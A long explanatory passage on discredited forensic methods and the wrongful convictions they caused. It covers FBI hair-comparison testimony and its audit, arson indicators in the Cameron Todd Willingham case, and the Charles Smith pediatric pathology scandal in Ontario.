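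Gaudette had tried to supply the missing number. According to slides posted by the National Academies, his 1974 study of head hair found 9 indistinguishable pairs out of 366,630, or about one in 40,700. Other researchers criticized his methods. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure the chance of a false match among likely suspects, which is what a jury needs to know. Most pairs of people have hair that is easy to tell apart because, for example, one is blond and the other has black hair. But if a witness describes a robber with short black hair, the police will look for suspects with short black hair, and a false match is far more likely among them than among people in general.

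Courts rarely questioned these gaps. Giannelli found perhaps one thorough judicial analysis of the method, by a federal court in Oklahoma in 1995. The court had stayed Ron Williamson's execution five days before it was due. It observed that the hair expert at his trial had not explained which of "approximately" 25 features agreed, or how many people would share them. DNA testing later cleared Williamson. An appeals court held that Daubert was the wrong test for reviewing an old state conviction, and other courts almost entirely ignored the Oklahoma court's analysis. In 1999, Kentucky's Supreme Court took "judicial notice" that hair comparison was reliable, a step that courts reserve for facts beyond reasonable dispute.

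### Nine false matches out of eighty

By the late 1990s, the FBI could check its examiners' hair comparisons with mitochondrial DNA, which laboratories can often recover from a hair without a root. People inherit this DNA from their mothers and share it with maternal relatives, so a match doesn't identify one person, but a clear mismatch shows that the hair came from someone else.

In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, Houck and Budowle (2002) reviewed 170 examinations of human hairs submitted to the FBI Laboratory between 1996 and 2000. The examiners had declared 80 microscopic associations, and mitochondrial DNA testing ruled out nine of them, so at least 11 percent of the declared associations linked a hair to the wrong person.

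The false positive rate is the share of comparisons of hairs from different people that examiners wrongly call a match. People often mistake this 11 percent for that rate. Both have the same numerator, the nine false matches, but the false positive rate's denominator includes the different-source comparisons that examiners got right and leaves out the true matches. The false positive rate would be 10 percent if there had been 90 different-source comparisons, and 50 percent if there had been only 18.

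Either figure can also change without the other. Suppose two laboratories each make 100 comparisons, and the examiners in both recognize every true match and have a false positive rate of 10 percent.

- In one city the police usually have the right suspect, so 80 of the comparisons involve hairs from the same person. The examiners declare 82 matches, and 2 of them, or about 2 percent, are false.
- In the other city the police are mostly guessing, and only 20 comparisons involve hairs from the same person. The examiners declare 28 matches, and 8 of them, or 29 percent, are false.

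The two figures are easy to confuse because both are called an "error rate", and Daubert tells judges to ask for the error rate without specifying which one. A juror in the second city who heard that the false positive rate was 10 percent might conclude that the match was 90 percent likely to be right, when the true figure would be 71 percent. Houck and Budowle's 11 percent is the share of matches that were wrong, but it describes only hairs from FBI cases in the late 1990s. It could be much higher where the police are worse at finding suspects, or much lower where they are better.

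The slides posted by the National Academies divide the same nine exclusions by 127 cases, which would lower the figure to 7 percent. They also defend the examiners with a comparison to blood typing. If a stain and a suspect are both type A, and DNA later shows that the blood is someone else's, the blood typing was still correct. Two people's hair can likewise look the same, so a false match needn't mean that the examiner misread the hair. This is a fair defense of the examiners' observations, but blood analysts had good data on how many people were type A and could give the jury a percentage. Hair examiners had no comparable data.

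Houck and Budowle concluded that microscopic comparison was still useful when combined with DNA testing. Guidelines posted by ASTEE, a society of trace-evidence examiners, recommend using the microscope first, because DNA testing destroys part of the hair, and considering a DNA test whenever the hair's source is crucial. This approach is sensible, but it came too late for people convicted in the 1970s and 1980s.

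### Santae Tribble

In 1978 someone wearing a stocking mask robbed a 63-year-old man and shot him dead on the front porch of his Washington home. Police found the mask nearby with 13 hairs on it. Mental Floss reports that an informant told police she thought a local 17-year-old, Santae Tribble, might have owned a gun like the .32-caliber weapon they believed the killer had used. They never found the gun.

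At Tribble's trial in 1980, a police informant testified that Tribble had admitted being involved, while several defense witnesses said he had been at his mother's in Maryland at the time, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair*. The mask was the only physical evidence. An FBI analyst told the jury that one hair from the mask matched Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics." In closing, the prosecution put the odds that the hair was someone else's at "one chance in 10 million."

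The analyst had not given that number, and nobody had the data to calculate it. Even so, the number made a resemblance between two hairs seem close to proof of identity, which could outweigh several alibi witnesses. The jury convicted Tribble, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years to life. He spent 28 years in prison. In 2012, after his release on parole, mitochondrial DNA testing contradicted the match, and a judge exonerated him that December.

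Two other Washington men, Donald Gates and Kirk Odom, had similar histories. At Gates's trial in 1982, the FBI's Michael Malone testified that Gates's hairs were "microscopically indistinguishable" from hairs on the victim's body. The government had reason to doubt Malone long before Gates was exonerated in 2009. *Forensic Science Evidence* recounts that a federal task force began reviewing the work of Malone and 12 other FBI examiners in the 1990s. In 2012 Spencer Hsu of the Washington Post reported that scores of defendants had never learned of the task force's findings.

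### The audit

In July 2012, the Justice Department and the FBI agreed to review old hair cases together with two of their usual opponents, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). That November the four organizations settled what an examiner could properly claim, and defined three kinds of overstatement:

1. stating or implying that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else;
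2. giving a probability, or calling a match likely or rare in a way that suggested valid statistics behind it;
3. citing the number of hairs examined in past cases, and how seldom two people's hair had looked alike, as evidence that the match was right.

An appeal to experience is weak evidence, even though it can sound modest. An examiner who has handled 10,000 hairs has usually compared each one only with hairs from a few people in the same case, not with all the others, so he doesn't know how many of them would match.

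By March 2015, the FBI had identified about 21,700 cases involving hair comparison. Reviewers kept the roughly 3,000 from before 2000 in which an examiner had linked the defendant to a hair, the defendant had been convicted and nobody had done a DNA test. They reviewed those for which they could get a trial transcript or a laboratory report, which were hard to obtain because some trials were more than 30 years old. They were looking for defendants who needed to be notified, and did not draw a random sample.

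The partners released interim results on April 20, 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015). Examiners had testified against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed so far, and had made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. Of 28 examiners, 26 had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. By then, states had executed nine of these defendants, and five had died of other causes on death row.

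The review halted at least one imminent execution. In 2013 Mississippi's Supreme Court voted 5–4 against delaying Willie Manning's execution for DNA testing. About a week later the Justice Department notified the state that FBI experts had given misleading testimony about hair and firearms at his trial, and the court granted a stay hours before he was due to be executed.

By 2018, reviewers had found erroneous statements in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93 percent, but in only half of 1,729 laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think the difference most likely arose because examiners wanted to help win the trial. In Emerson Stevens's case, for example, the FBI's Myron Scholberg wrote that a hair "could have originated" from the victim, then added on the witness stand that it had "a unique pattern."

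But there are more ordinary explanations too. Testimony is longer than a report, so an examiner has more chances to overstate the evidence. Many of the reports may also have come from cases that ended in guilty pleas, which could differ from cases that went to trial. Comparing each report with the testimony from the same case would help settle the question, but the FBI has not released the transcripts or even the names of the cases.

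### What the audit did not show

The audit measured how often examiners overstated what a match meant. If an examiner said that a hair could only be the defendant's, reviewers counted an error even if the hair was the defendant's. The false positive rate therefore cannot be inferred from the 96 percent figure. Some newspapers and magazines nonetheless took the results to mean that the FBI had faked an entire field of science.

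Kaye (2015) argues in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science* that a match can be at least slightly useful evidence of a shared source. He also doubts that the audit measured overstatement reliably and wants the materials opened to outside researchers. His doubts are reasonable because the FBI has published little about how reviewers classified statements. Still, overstatement could have been unusual only if reviewers were wrong about a very large share of the transcripts.

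Careful wording did not make the evidence safe. At Steven Avery's 1985 rape trial in Wisconsin, a state analyst testified that a hair from his shirt was "consistent" with the victim's. She conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another, and that she could say only that a common source was "not impossible". This testimony would have passed the audit, yet Avery was innocent of the rape.

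Cole and colleagues examined 99 exonerations in which examiners from outside the FBI had linked a hair to the case against the defendant. By the audit's criteria, the examiners had overstated the match in 39 percent of these cases and described it appropriately in the other 61 percent.

This doesn't prove that careful testimony is as dangerous as exaggeration, because if most examiners outside the FBI were careful, careful testimony would turn up in most wrongful convictions even if it misled fewer juries. The best available comparison comes from Texas, where the state's forensic science commission reviewed trials in general rather than exonerations and found overstatement in 25 of 58, or 43 percent. Exaggeration was no more common in the wrongful convictions than in ordinary Texas trials. The samples are small and Texas may not be typical, but the comparison gives little reason to think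 better wording alone would have protected innocent defendants.

An earlier study had reached a similar figure. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) looked for the trial transcripts of all 156 people they had identified who were cleared by DNA after trials with forensic testimony, and found 137. In 82 of those trials, or 60 percent, prosecution analysts had drawn conclusions that misstated the data or had no data behind them. Hair comparison testimony had these flaws in 25 of the 65 trials that included it, or 38 percent.

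Most of these defendants had been convicted of rape in the 1980s, and all of them were innocent, so the study can't show how common invalid testimony was in ordinary trials. But 72 analysts from 25 states had given invalid testimony, so the problem wasn't limited to a few bad analysts. Daubert relied on cross-examination to expose weak evidence, but defense lawyers in these trials rarely questioned the analysts about their invalid testimony and rarely hired experts of their own.

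### How the FBI's habits formed and spread

The FBI commissioned a root-cause review from ABS Group, a consulting firm, which in 2018 mainly blamed insufficient leadership and overconfident laboratory managers.

The managers had plenty of warning. In 1985 the FBI hosted an international symposium on hair comparison at Quantico, Virginia. The FBI's senior representatives accepted that hair could not identify a unique individual, and a committee proposed wording for reports and testimony. At the symposium, the forensic scientist Peter De Forest complained about experts who wrote cautious reports and then told juries that they had never seen hair from two people that looked alike. The FBI adopted no formal guidance after the meeting.

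After a complaint in 1991, managers advised against saying "perfect match". When the judge in O.J. Simpson's 1995 trial barred an FBI examiner from using "match", the head of the hair unit told examiners to stop using the word. But according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012. Two former heads of the unit, one of them Scholberg, said in hindsight that they had not been properly trained to tell jurors how often different people's hair might appear to match.

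The FBI also taught two-week courses over 25 years to several hundred state and local examiners, or thousands by other estimates, and the teaching included some of the same flawed language. Course notes kept by Joyce Gilchrist, a disgraced forensic scientist, suggest that the FBI taught her to get around the method's limits by telling juries how rarely she had seen different people's hair match.

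State and local analysts trained by the FBI seem to have exaggerated less often than the FBI's own analysts, judging by the Texas and exoneration figures. But they worked on far more of the cases known to have ended in wrongful convictions. FBI analysts had testified in 19 of the 125 exoneration cases involving hair evidence that Cole and colleagues analyzed.

The FBI's audit did not cover the work of state and local examiners. The FBI urged states to conduct their own reviews, but by December 2023 Cole and colleagues could identify no more than 17 that had started one. No state had published its results, and only Texas had shared its data with them. Some laboratories still compare hairs under the microscope, and *Technical Procedure for Microscopic Hair Analysis* (2025), a state laboratory's manual, includes instructions for doing so.

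## Arson folklore and the execution of Cameron Todd Willingham

A fire investigator has to decide whether there was a crime at all, while bite-mark and hair examiners try to connect a suspect to one. If the investigator mistakes an accident for arson, the police will look for a culprit who doesn't exist, probably starting with whoever survived the fire.

For decades, American investigators decided whether a fire was arson by looking for signs that older colleagues had taught them. Giannelli notes that, according to a 1977 government survey, the common signs had received "little or no scientific testing." Texas used these signs to convict Cameron Todd Willingham of murdering his three daughters, and executed him in 2004.

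### The fire and the trial

The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 09.01* (2011) and the expert review attached to it describe the case in detail. On the morning of December 23, 1991, a fire at Willingham's house in Corsicana, Texas, killed his three daughters, Amber and the twins, Karmon and Kameron. Willingham told investigators that he went back to sleep after his wife, Stacy, left to run errands, and woke to find the house full of smoke and Amber calling him. He told her to get out, then crawled into the children's bedroom to look for the twins but couldn't find them. When burning debris fell on his shoulder, he left by the front door. Neighbors saw him outside, shouting that his babies were burning. He broke the bedroom windows, and flames came out. Police eventually handcuffed him to keep him from going back in.

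Douglas Fogg, Corsicana's assistant fire chief, investigated with Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal who arrived four days after the fire. Vasquez found puddle-shaped burns on the floor, charring low on the walls, cracked window glass, melted aluminum and what he took to be three separate starting points. He concluded that someone had poured a flammable liquid through the children's bedroom, the hallway and the porch.

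At the trial in August 1992, Vasquez told the jury, "The fire does not lie. It tells me the truth." He said he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires, and that nearly all of them were arson. He also testified that the fire showed an intent to kill the children. Willingham's lawyer got Vasquez to agree that an intruder could have set the fire, and Fogg to agree that he could not rule out a child playing with a lighter, but neither man changed his opinion.

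The defense called no fire expert, because the one it had consulted agreed with the prosecution. Johnny Webb, a jail inmate, testified that Willingham had confessed to him. The jury convicted Willingham, and he was sentenced to death.

No judge had checked whether the investigators' methods worked. The Supreme Court did not decide Daubert until the following year, and the commission found that Texas judges at the time readily admitted fire investigators' testimony and let juries decide how much weight to give it.

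### Flashover

Most of Vasquez's signs rested on the assumption that a fire burns upward from where it starts, so that heavy damage near the floor needs a special explanation. This is roughly true of small or outdoor fires, but not once a fire in a closed room gets hot enough.

Hot smoke rises from the burning object, hits the ceiling and spreads out to the walls. It then builds up into a layer that gets deeper and hotter and radiates heat onto everything below. The energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so smoke that heats up from 300°C to 600°C (573 to 873 kelvin) radiates about 5.4 times as much. At around 600°C, the radiation is strong enough to ignite carpet and furniture that no flame has touched.

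This transition, called flashover, can happen within minutes of ignition, and afterwards the whole room is burning, including the floor. Witnesses in Corsicana described something like it. They said flames suddenly burst from the windows, and one neighbor called it an explosion. Flashover also explains why Willingham's bare feet weren't burned, which Vasquez had found suspicious. If he left before the flashover, the floor wasn't yet on fire.

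### The signs of arson

Investigators believed that crazed glass, which has a web of fine cracks, had heated unusually fast, probably because of a liquid fuel. Research later showed that the cracks form when hot glass cools quickly, as it does when firefighters spray it with water. Firefighters had sprayed the Willingham house, so crazed glass there was not evidence of how the fire began.

Burning liquid can leave an irregular, puddle-shaped mark on a floor, known as a pour pattern. But after flashover the whole floor covering burns, synthetic carpet melts into puddles, and burning objects fall and leave more marks. Drafts from doors and windows make some areas burn harder than others. In full-scale tests published in 1997, fully developed room fires created such patterns and also destroyed any that a real pour had left. An investigator who sees a puddle shape in a burned-out room therefore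 can't tell whether burning liquid made it.

The amount of liquid needed should also have raised doubts. Craig Beyler, a fire scientist who later reviewed the case for the commission, cited research showing that a gallon of liquid covers about 57 square feet of hard floor. Soaking a 150-square-foot bedroom would take about 2.6 gallons on a hard floor, or 12 to 25 gallons on carpet, which absorbs far more.

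**Low and deep burning.** "All fire goes up," Vasquez told the jury, so he took charring on the floor and lower walls as a sign of poured liquid. Radiation from the smoke layer causes the same damage. Poured fuel is a poor explanation for deep charring because it burns off too quickly. One investigator wrote in 1982 that a gasoline spill burns for about 40 seconds.

Vasquez also thought that accelerants make a fire abnormally hot. He testified that wood burns at no more than 800°F and aluminum melts at 1,200°F, so only an accelerant could have melted the aluminum at the front door. In fact, both wood and liquid fuels burn with flames at around 2,000°F. An accelerant helps a fire start and spread, but it adds little to the total fuel. The 2.6 gallons in the example above would weigh about 16 pounds, while the ordinary contents of a room that size weigh around 750 pounds.

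Two unconnected fires in one house would be good evidence of arson. But a single fire often leaves several badly burned areas, because radiation can ignite objects across a room and burning curtains or bedding can drop and start new fires. In Corsicana, the bedroom fire could have spread into the hall and out through the front door. The earliest witnesses saw smoke coming from the house but no flames on the porch, which is hard to reconcile with Vasquez's theory that someone had set a separate fire there.

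Accelerant in the bedroom would have supported the investigators, but the only sample that tested positive in the laboratory came from the front doorway, near a porch where the family kept a charcoal grill and lighter fluid. The prosecutor told the jury that the rest of the liquid had burned away. Under that argument, a positive test would prove arson, but no result could count against it. The argument was also chemically doubtful, since a 1983 experiment had found that traces of accelerant can survive a fully developed room fire.

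### Test fires

In 1991, prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, were preparing a case against Gerald Lewis over a house fire on Lime Street that had killed six people. Lewis said the fire had started on a sofa. To test his account, two fire experts working for the prosecution, John Lentini and John DeHaan, furnished a nearly identical house on the same street and set fire to the sofa. They expected to disprove his story, but the room reached flashover in less than five minutes, and the fire left patterns that they would previously have blamed on gasoline. The prosecutors dropped the charges.

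One test fire can show that an accidental fire can produce the supposed signs of arson, but not how often investigators get the wrong answer. In 2005 Steven Carman, a federal fire investigator, ran an exercise that came closer to measuring their error rate. After he and his colleagues let a furnished room burn past flashover, three of 53 investigators correctly identified the quarter of the room where the fire had started.

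If the investigators had all guessed at random, about 13 would have been right. To do so much worse than chance, they must have been using a rule that led them to the wrong place. They probably looked for the heaviest damage, which before flashover is often where the fire began. After flashover, a fire burns hardest where it gets the most air, such as near an open door. The exercise shows that many investigators can make the same mistake, but it involved only one kind of fire, so it doesn't give a general error rate.

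### Why experience didn't correct them

Vasquez had investigated more than a thousand fires but learned little from them. He could have learned from experience only if somebody had told him when he was wrong.

An investigator who calls a fire arson almost never finds out what really caused it. If the jury convicts, the investigator takes this as confirmation, even though the jury relied on the investigator's testimony. A confession may not be independent confirmation either, because a suspect who hears that science has proved his guilt may confess to get a shorter sentence. If the jury acquits, the investigator can conclude that a guilty person went free. An investigator who called every fire arson could therefore work for thirty years without discovering a mistake.

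Training had the same problem, because mentors couldn't check their answers either. According to DeHaan's comments to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, investigators mostly learned one-on-one from a mentor, and many gained their experience from buildings that had already burned. Vasquez's remark about the fire not lying was also secondhand. A Houston investigator told the commission that instructors commonly used such language in training seminars.

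Vasquez's claim that nearly all his fires were arson may also have reflected how he got his cases. Local departments usually called the state fire marshal's office when they already suspected arson, so he saw many suspicious fires. His own conclusions about those fires then produced the high arson rate that made the next fire look suspicious.

### NFPA 921 and the resistance to it

In 1992, the year of Willingham's trial, the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire-safety standards, published a guide to fire investigation called NFPA 921. It told investigators to collect data, form hypotheses about the cause, and test each one against the facts and fire science. If more than one hypothesis survived, the investigator should call the cause undetermined. The guide also explained the limits of the traditional signs of arson.

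An expert whom Giannelli quotes described investigators' initial response to the guide as "overwhelmingly negative." If the guide was right, many of them had been giving bad testimony for years, and some of the people they had helped convict might be innocent. The Texas fire marshal's office said it had begun using the guide almost immediately, but until the late 1990s it kept only one copy in each regional office.

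Some in the field also tried to avoid judicial scrutiny. In *Michigan Millers v. Benfield* (1998), an insurance company refused to pay for a house fire that its investigator considered arson. The company argued that *Daubert* didn't apply to him because he relied on experience rather than science. His own description of his work as scientific weakened that argument, and the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of his testimony. The International Association of Arson Investigators made a similar argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Kumho Tire*, and the Court rejected it.

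If fire investigation wasn't science, judges had more reason to be careful with it. Witnesses were telling jurors that only an accelerant could have caused certain burn patterns, which is a claim about physics and chemistry whether or not the witness calls himself a scientist.

Experts still cited the old signs of arson in court. After a fatal fire in Michigan in 1995, two prosecution experts testified that the burn patterns made them sure it was arson, even though the laboratory had found no accelerant. A dog handler told the jury that his dog Samantha was "1000 times" better than the laboratory at detecting accelerants. NFPA 921 recommends against relying on a dog's alert that a laboratory hasn't confirmed, because dogs also react to chemicals that ordinary materials give off when they burn. The defendant, Andrew Babick, received two life sentences, and a federal appeals court refused to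 overturn them in 2010. In a 2013 survey of 586 public-sector fire investigators, nearly 40 percent still didn't know that rapid cooling causes crazed glass.

### Hurst's report and the execution

Willingham's appeals failed for more than a decade. In early 2004 his lawyer asked Gerald Hurst, a chemist and fire expert, to review the evidence. According to the journalist Sue Russell, Hurst rejected all 20 supposed arson indicators. He wrote that a modern fire analyst might wonder "how anyone could make so many critical errors."

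On February 13, the lawyer sent Hurst's report to the governor, Rick Perry, and to the state's parole board. Texas's highest criminal court ruled that Willingham's new petition didn't meet the legal requirements for newly discovered evidence of innocence. Perry didn't stop the execution, and Willingham died by lethal injection on February 17, still saying he was innocent.

Ernest Willis was on the same death row as Willingham. A jury convicted him in 1987 of setting a house fire in Iraan, Texas, that killed two women. Like Willingham, he had escaped the fire. The investigators also relied on floor patterns and low burning, and all ten of their laboratory samples came back negative.

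In August 2004 a federal judge overturned Willis's conviction on grounds other than fire science. The state had given him antipsychotic drugs during his trial and withheld a psychiatric report, and his lawyers had performed badly. The local prosecutor, Ori White, who had to decide whether to retry him, asked for a review of the fire evidence. Hurst found it as weak as the evidence against Willingham. White dropped the case, and Willis left prison that October, less than eight months after Willingham's execution. Texas later recognized him as innocent. The main difference between the two cases was that Willis's trial had procedural defects serious enough to make a prosecutor re-examine the science.

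### The commission's inquiry

The Innocence Project asked the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which the state had created in 2005, to examine both cases. With the request, it submitted a review in which five fire experts rejected every indicator used against Willingham. An investigator from the fire marshal's office had defended the old signs to the *Chicago Tribune*, saying, "They were true then, but they aren't now," and the five experts replied that the laws of physics hadn't changed.

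The commission hired Beyler, who reported in August 2009. He concluded that neither investigation could support a finding of arson, by modern standards or by those of the time. Textbooks in the 1980s had already warned that floor patterns could mislead. Investigators claimed to use a process of elimination, which required them to rule out every other cause, but Fogg and Vasquez had admitted on the witness stand that they hadn't done so.

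Beyler was due to discuss his findings at a meeting on October 2. Two days earlier, Governor Perry, who was running for reelection, replaced three of the commission's members. The new chairman, a prosecutor named John Bradley, canceled the meeting. Perry's critics suspected a cover-up. His motives are hard to prove, but he had an obvious interest in the commission's conclusions because he had allowed the execution to go ahead.

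The inquiry continued in a weaker form. By July 2010, commissioners had concluded that the science was flawed but that the investigators hadn't been negligent in relying on it, according to the Austin Chronicle's *Who to Blame for Faulty Fire Science?* (2010). They disagreed with Beyler about the investigators, not the fire. The commission later found that investigators had no uniform standard of practice in the early 1990s, and that it was hard to tell how many had read or understood the new science. Both views may be right, since the warnings were in print but much of the trade ignored them.

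In August 2010, the fire marshal's office wrote to the commission that "we stand by the original investigator's report and conclusions." The commission called this position untenable.

The commission's report of April 2011 explained the limits of each of the main signs. It made 17 recommendations, including that judges hold admissibility hearings in all arson cases. But it didn't rule on negligence, because the fire marshal's office and the Corsicana fire department had challenged the commission's authority to investigate. That July the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, advised that the commission could not evaluate evidence that had been tested or offered in court before September 2005. This ruled out the evidence in both cases, and in October the commission closed the inquiry without ruling on negligence.

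### Was Willingham innocent?

The prosecution's defenders also argued that Willingham was guilty even if the fire evidence was bad. John Jackson, who had prosecuted him, conceded in 2009 that the arson testimony was flawed but pointed to other evidence. Willingham had beaten his wife. His burns were minor, and he had refused a lie-detector test. A refrigerator blocked the back door. Neighbors had seen him move his car away from the flames, and one thought he could have gone back inside for the children. Webb also said Willingham had confessed.

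Most of this evidence is weak. Innocent people also refuse lie-detector tests, and Fogg later said that the refrigerator had nothing to do with the fire. Willingham was violent toward his wife, but that doesn't show that he set fire to his house. Witnesses also described him as distraught, and firefighters and police had to hold him back. Webb later recanted and said that Jackson had helped him in return for his testimony. Jackson denied it, and a jury cleared him of misconduct in 2017.

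The bigger problem is that all of this evidence was meant to show who set the fire, and without the investigators' testimony there was little reason to think anyone had. Moving the car looks callous if Willingham had just killed his children, but if the fire was accidental, he might have panicked and tried to stop the car from exploding.

None of the reviews proved that Willingham was innocent. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Innocence* (2025), the experts thought investigators should have called the cause "undetermined." Such a fire could still be arson, since someone can burn down a house with a match and no accelerant. Giannelli describes the case as the execution of an innocent man, which is a stronger claim than the fire science supports. The science does establish that the state had no sound basis for telling the jury that a crime had taken place, and that should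 have been enough to prevent a conviction.

### Later reviews

The Texas fire marshal's office agreed in 2011 to review its old arson convictions with the Innocence Project of Texas, and a 2013 state law made it easier for prisoners to challenge convictions based on outdated science. Other states had similar cases. Pennsylvania released Han Tak Lee in 2014, after 25 years in prison for a fire that killed his daughter. The expert at his trial had relied on crazed glass, burn patterns and the fire's supposed intensity. Tennessee released Claude Garrett in 2022, after nearly 30 years in prison.

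Fire investigation has improved, but a guidance document by Beyler and other members of the standards organization that NIST created says that investigation units still need to fully adopt the scientific method and have their work reviewed for bias.

Even a retrial doesn't always settle what happened. Ed Graf had been in a Texas prison since 1988, convicted of burning his two stepsons to death in a shed. A court overturned the conviction in 2013 because of the fire evidence, and prosecutors tried him again the next year. While the jury was deliberating, Graf pleaded guilty in a deal that let him leave prison almost immediately. An innocent man facing the possibility of dying in prison might have taken the same deal, so the plea doesn't prove that the original investigators were right.

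## Charles Smith and the Goudge inquiry in Ontario

When a young child dies unexpectedly, a pathologist, like a fire investigator, may have to decide whether there was a crime. Charles Smith of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children was Ontario's leading authority on such deaths in the 1990s. Forensic pathology, unlike bite-mark comparison, is a recognized medical specialty, but Smith had never trained in it. Courts convicted parents and other caregivers partly on his opinions, many of which were wrong. In 2007 the province asked Stephen Goudge, a judge of its Court of Appeal, to investigate.

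### How Smith became the authority

A pediatric pathologist mostly studies children's diseases, while a forensic pathologist learns to recognize injuries, estimate when they happened, and distinguish them from changes after death. Smith joined the hospital's staff in 1981 as a pediatric pathologist, according to the Inquiry into Pediatric Forensic Pathology in Ontario's *Dr. Smith and the Practice of Pediatric Forensic Pathology* (2008). Canada offered no certification in forensic pathology, and most people in the field thought pediatric pathologists were the right doctors to perform autopsies on children. Smith said he had never considered that forensic training might help him.

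In 1991 the province and the hospital set up a pediatric forensic pathology unit. The following year James Young, Ontario's chief coroner, recommended Smith as its director, and the hospital's head of pathology appointed him. The head of pathology wasn't a forensic pathologist and couldn't assess Smith's forensic skills. By his own estimate, Smith had worked on only 10 to 15 criminally suspicious cases. Nobody else at the hospital had both the time and the desire to do the job.

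The title established Smith's reputation. He lectured to coroners, police officers and prosecutors, and the inquiry found that his standing owed more to these talks than to his casework. In 1994 he told a court that he had probably performed more pediatric forensic autopsies than anyone else in Canada. His large caseload did not prove that his conclusions were accurate, and the same was true of Vasquez's fire investigations in Texas.

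Each institution relied on the others' trust in Smith. The coroner's office trusted him because he was a specialist at a famous hospital, police and prosecutors because the coroner's office had chosen him, and judges because other courts had accepted him as a witness. The hospital evaluated only his hospital work, as the Affected Families Group's *Final Closing Submissions* to the inquiry point out, and counted his directorship in his favor. Its doctors had concerns about his surgical pathology in 1997 and 1998 but didn't tell the coroner's office.

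Other doctors deferred to him too. In 1997 Smith concluded that someone had stabbed seven-year-old Sharon to death, probably with scissors, and prosecutors charged her mother with murder. When several experts met to discuss the case, only a junior pathologist thought a dog might have caused the wounds, and he didn't press the point, according to AIDWYC and the Mullins-Johnson Group, which represented wrongly convicted people at the inquiry. He was right. The wounds had scraped and bruised edges, unlike cuts from a sharp blade, and most were on the neck and upper arms, where a dog can grip. Smith had told the court that he was better qualified to assess a child's penetrating wounds than a forensic pathologist used to examining adults.

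### The Timmins babysitter

The best chance to stop Smith came before he was appointed director. In 1988, a 16-month-old girl named Amber died in Timmins, in northern Ontario, while in the care of a 12-year-old babysitter, whom the courts called S.M. The babysitter said Amber had fallen downstairs. Smith concluded that S.M. had shaken Amber to death, and prosecutors charged S.M. with manslaughter.

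The authorities had Amber's body exhumed for an autopsy. Beforehand, according to police notes, Young told officers that bruising between the scalp and the skull would tend to support the babysitter's account, and that its absence would strongly suggest shaking. Smith found a bruise on the forehead and a matching one on the scalp beneath it. He dismissed the injury as trivial and apparently assumed it had happened before Amber collapsed. At least four defense experts who studied the autopsy photographs thought the bruising was consistent with a fall.

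The experts also disagreed about whether a short fall could kill a child. Many doctors then believed it couldn't, but some published research suggested it could. Another new study suggested that shaking was unlikely to be fatal unless the child's head also struck something.

CTV News' *Pathology system failed at top end* reports that the trial lasted almost two years and that nine experts disagreed with Smith. Justice Patrick Dunn acquitted S.M. in 1991. In his written reasons, Dunn raised serious doubts about Smith's competence and objectivity. Smith had called the autopsy a "fishing expedition" that the experts were pessimistic about, which suggested that he had made up his mind beforehand. He had also relied on anecdotes and on generalizations about who shakes babies. Michael Pollanen, later Ontario's chief forensic pathologist, called Dunn's analysis "masterful".

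Dunn had no medical training, but unlike most courts that heard Smith, he also heard from a group of well-qualified experts willing to contradict Smith. They came from Canada and several American jurisdictions, so they were not part of Smith's professional circle. All the prosecution's witnesses from the Hospital for Sick Children agreed with Smith, and a judge who heard only from them would have thought the science was settled. Dunn could ask each side to explain the same bruise. He also had to give reasons for his verdict, which a Canadian jury doesn't do.

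In January 1992, prosecutors, members of the hospital's child-abuse team and Smith met to discuss the ruling. According to the Affected Families Group, they dismissed its value as a precedent because a family court judge was "at the bottom of the heap". Less than six weeks later, Young recommended Smith for the directorship. Young admitted to the inquiry that he had missed opportunities to take Dunn's criticism seriously. Over the next nine years, Smith kept insisting in letters and testimony that new research supported his view of household falls, even as evidence grew that such falls could occasionally kill.

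### William Mullins-Johnson

In 1993 a four-year-old girl, Valin, died in Sault Ste. Marie, and suspicion fell on her uncle, William Mullins-Johnson. The pathologist who performed the autopsy asked Smith for a second opinion. Smith had never been involved in the autopsy of a sexually abused child, but he concluded that someone had strangled and sexually assaulted Valin.

Smith had mistaken ordinary changes after death for injuries. Blood can settle in a dead body in ways that resemble bruises, and the muscles of the anus relax. He had also blamed an assault for damage caused by cutting the tissue or preparing it for the microscope.

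Other doctors agreed with Smith to varying degrees. The defense had hired James Ferris, a respected forensic pathologist, but he later admitted that Smith and other doctors had "unduly influenced" his opinions. The jury convicted Mullins-Johnson of first-degree murder in September 1994.

Agreement between experts is much less informative when they influence each other. Suppose each doctor misreads findings like these one time in ten. If three doctors work independently, all three will be wrong about one time in 1,000. If two of them follow the first, all three will be wrong one time in ten. The jury hears three doctors agree in both cases, so it can't tell which happened.

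Years later, qualified forensic pathologists re-examined the case. They needed the original tissue samples, which were missing until hospital staff found them in Smith's office. The pathologists found no evidence of sexual abuse and said the cause of death was unascertained. CTV News' *Criminal cases in which Smith played a key role* reports that they concluded Valin died of natural causes, which goes further than the inquiry's account. As in Willingham's case, there was no sound evidence of a crime. The Court of Appeal acquitted Mullins-Johnson in October 2007, after he had spent more than 12 years in prison.

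### The supervisors

Ontario had a system for reviewing autopsy reports, but it was very unlikely to catch these errors. From 1995 the chief forensic pathologist, David Chiasson, was responsible for checking about 1,500 reports a year, roughly six every working day. He didn't look at photographs or tissue slides, so he couldn't tell whether a pathologist had misread an injury. No one in the pediatric unit had to review Smith's reports, although he reviewed his colleagues' reports before they went out.

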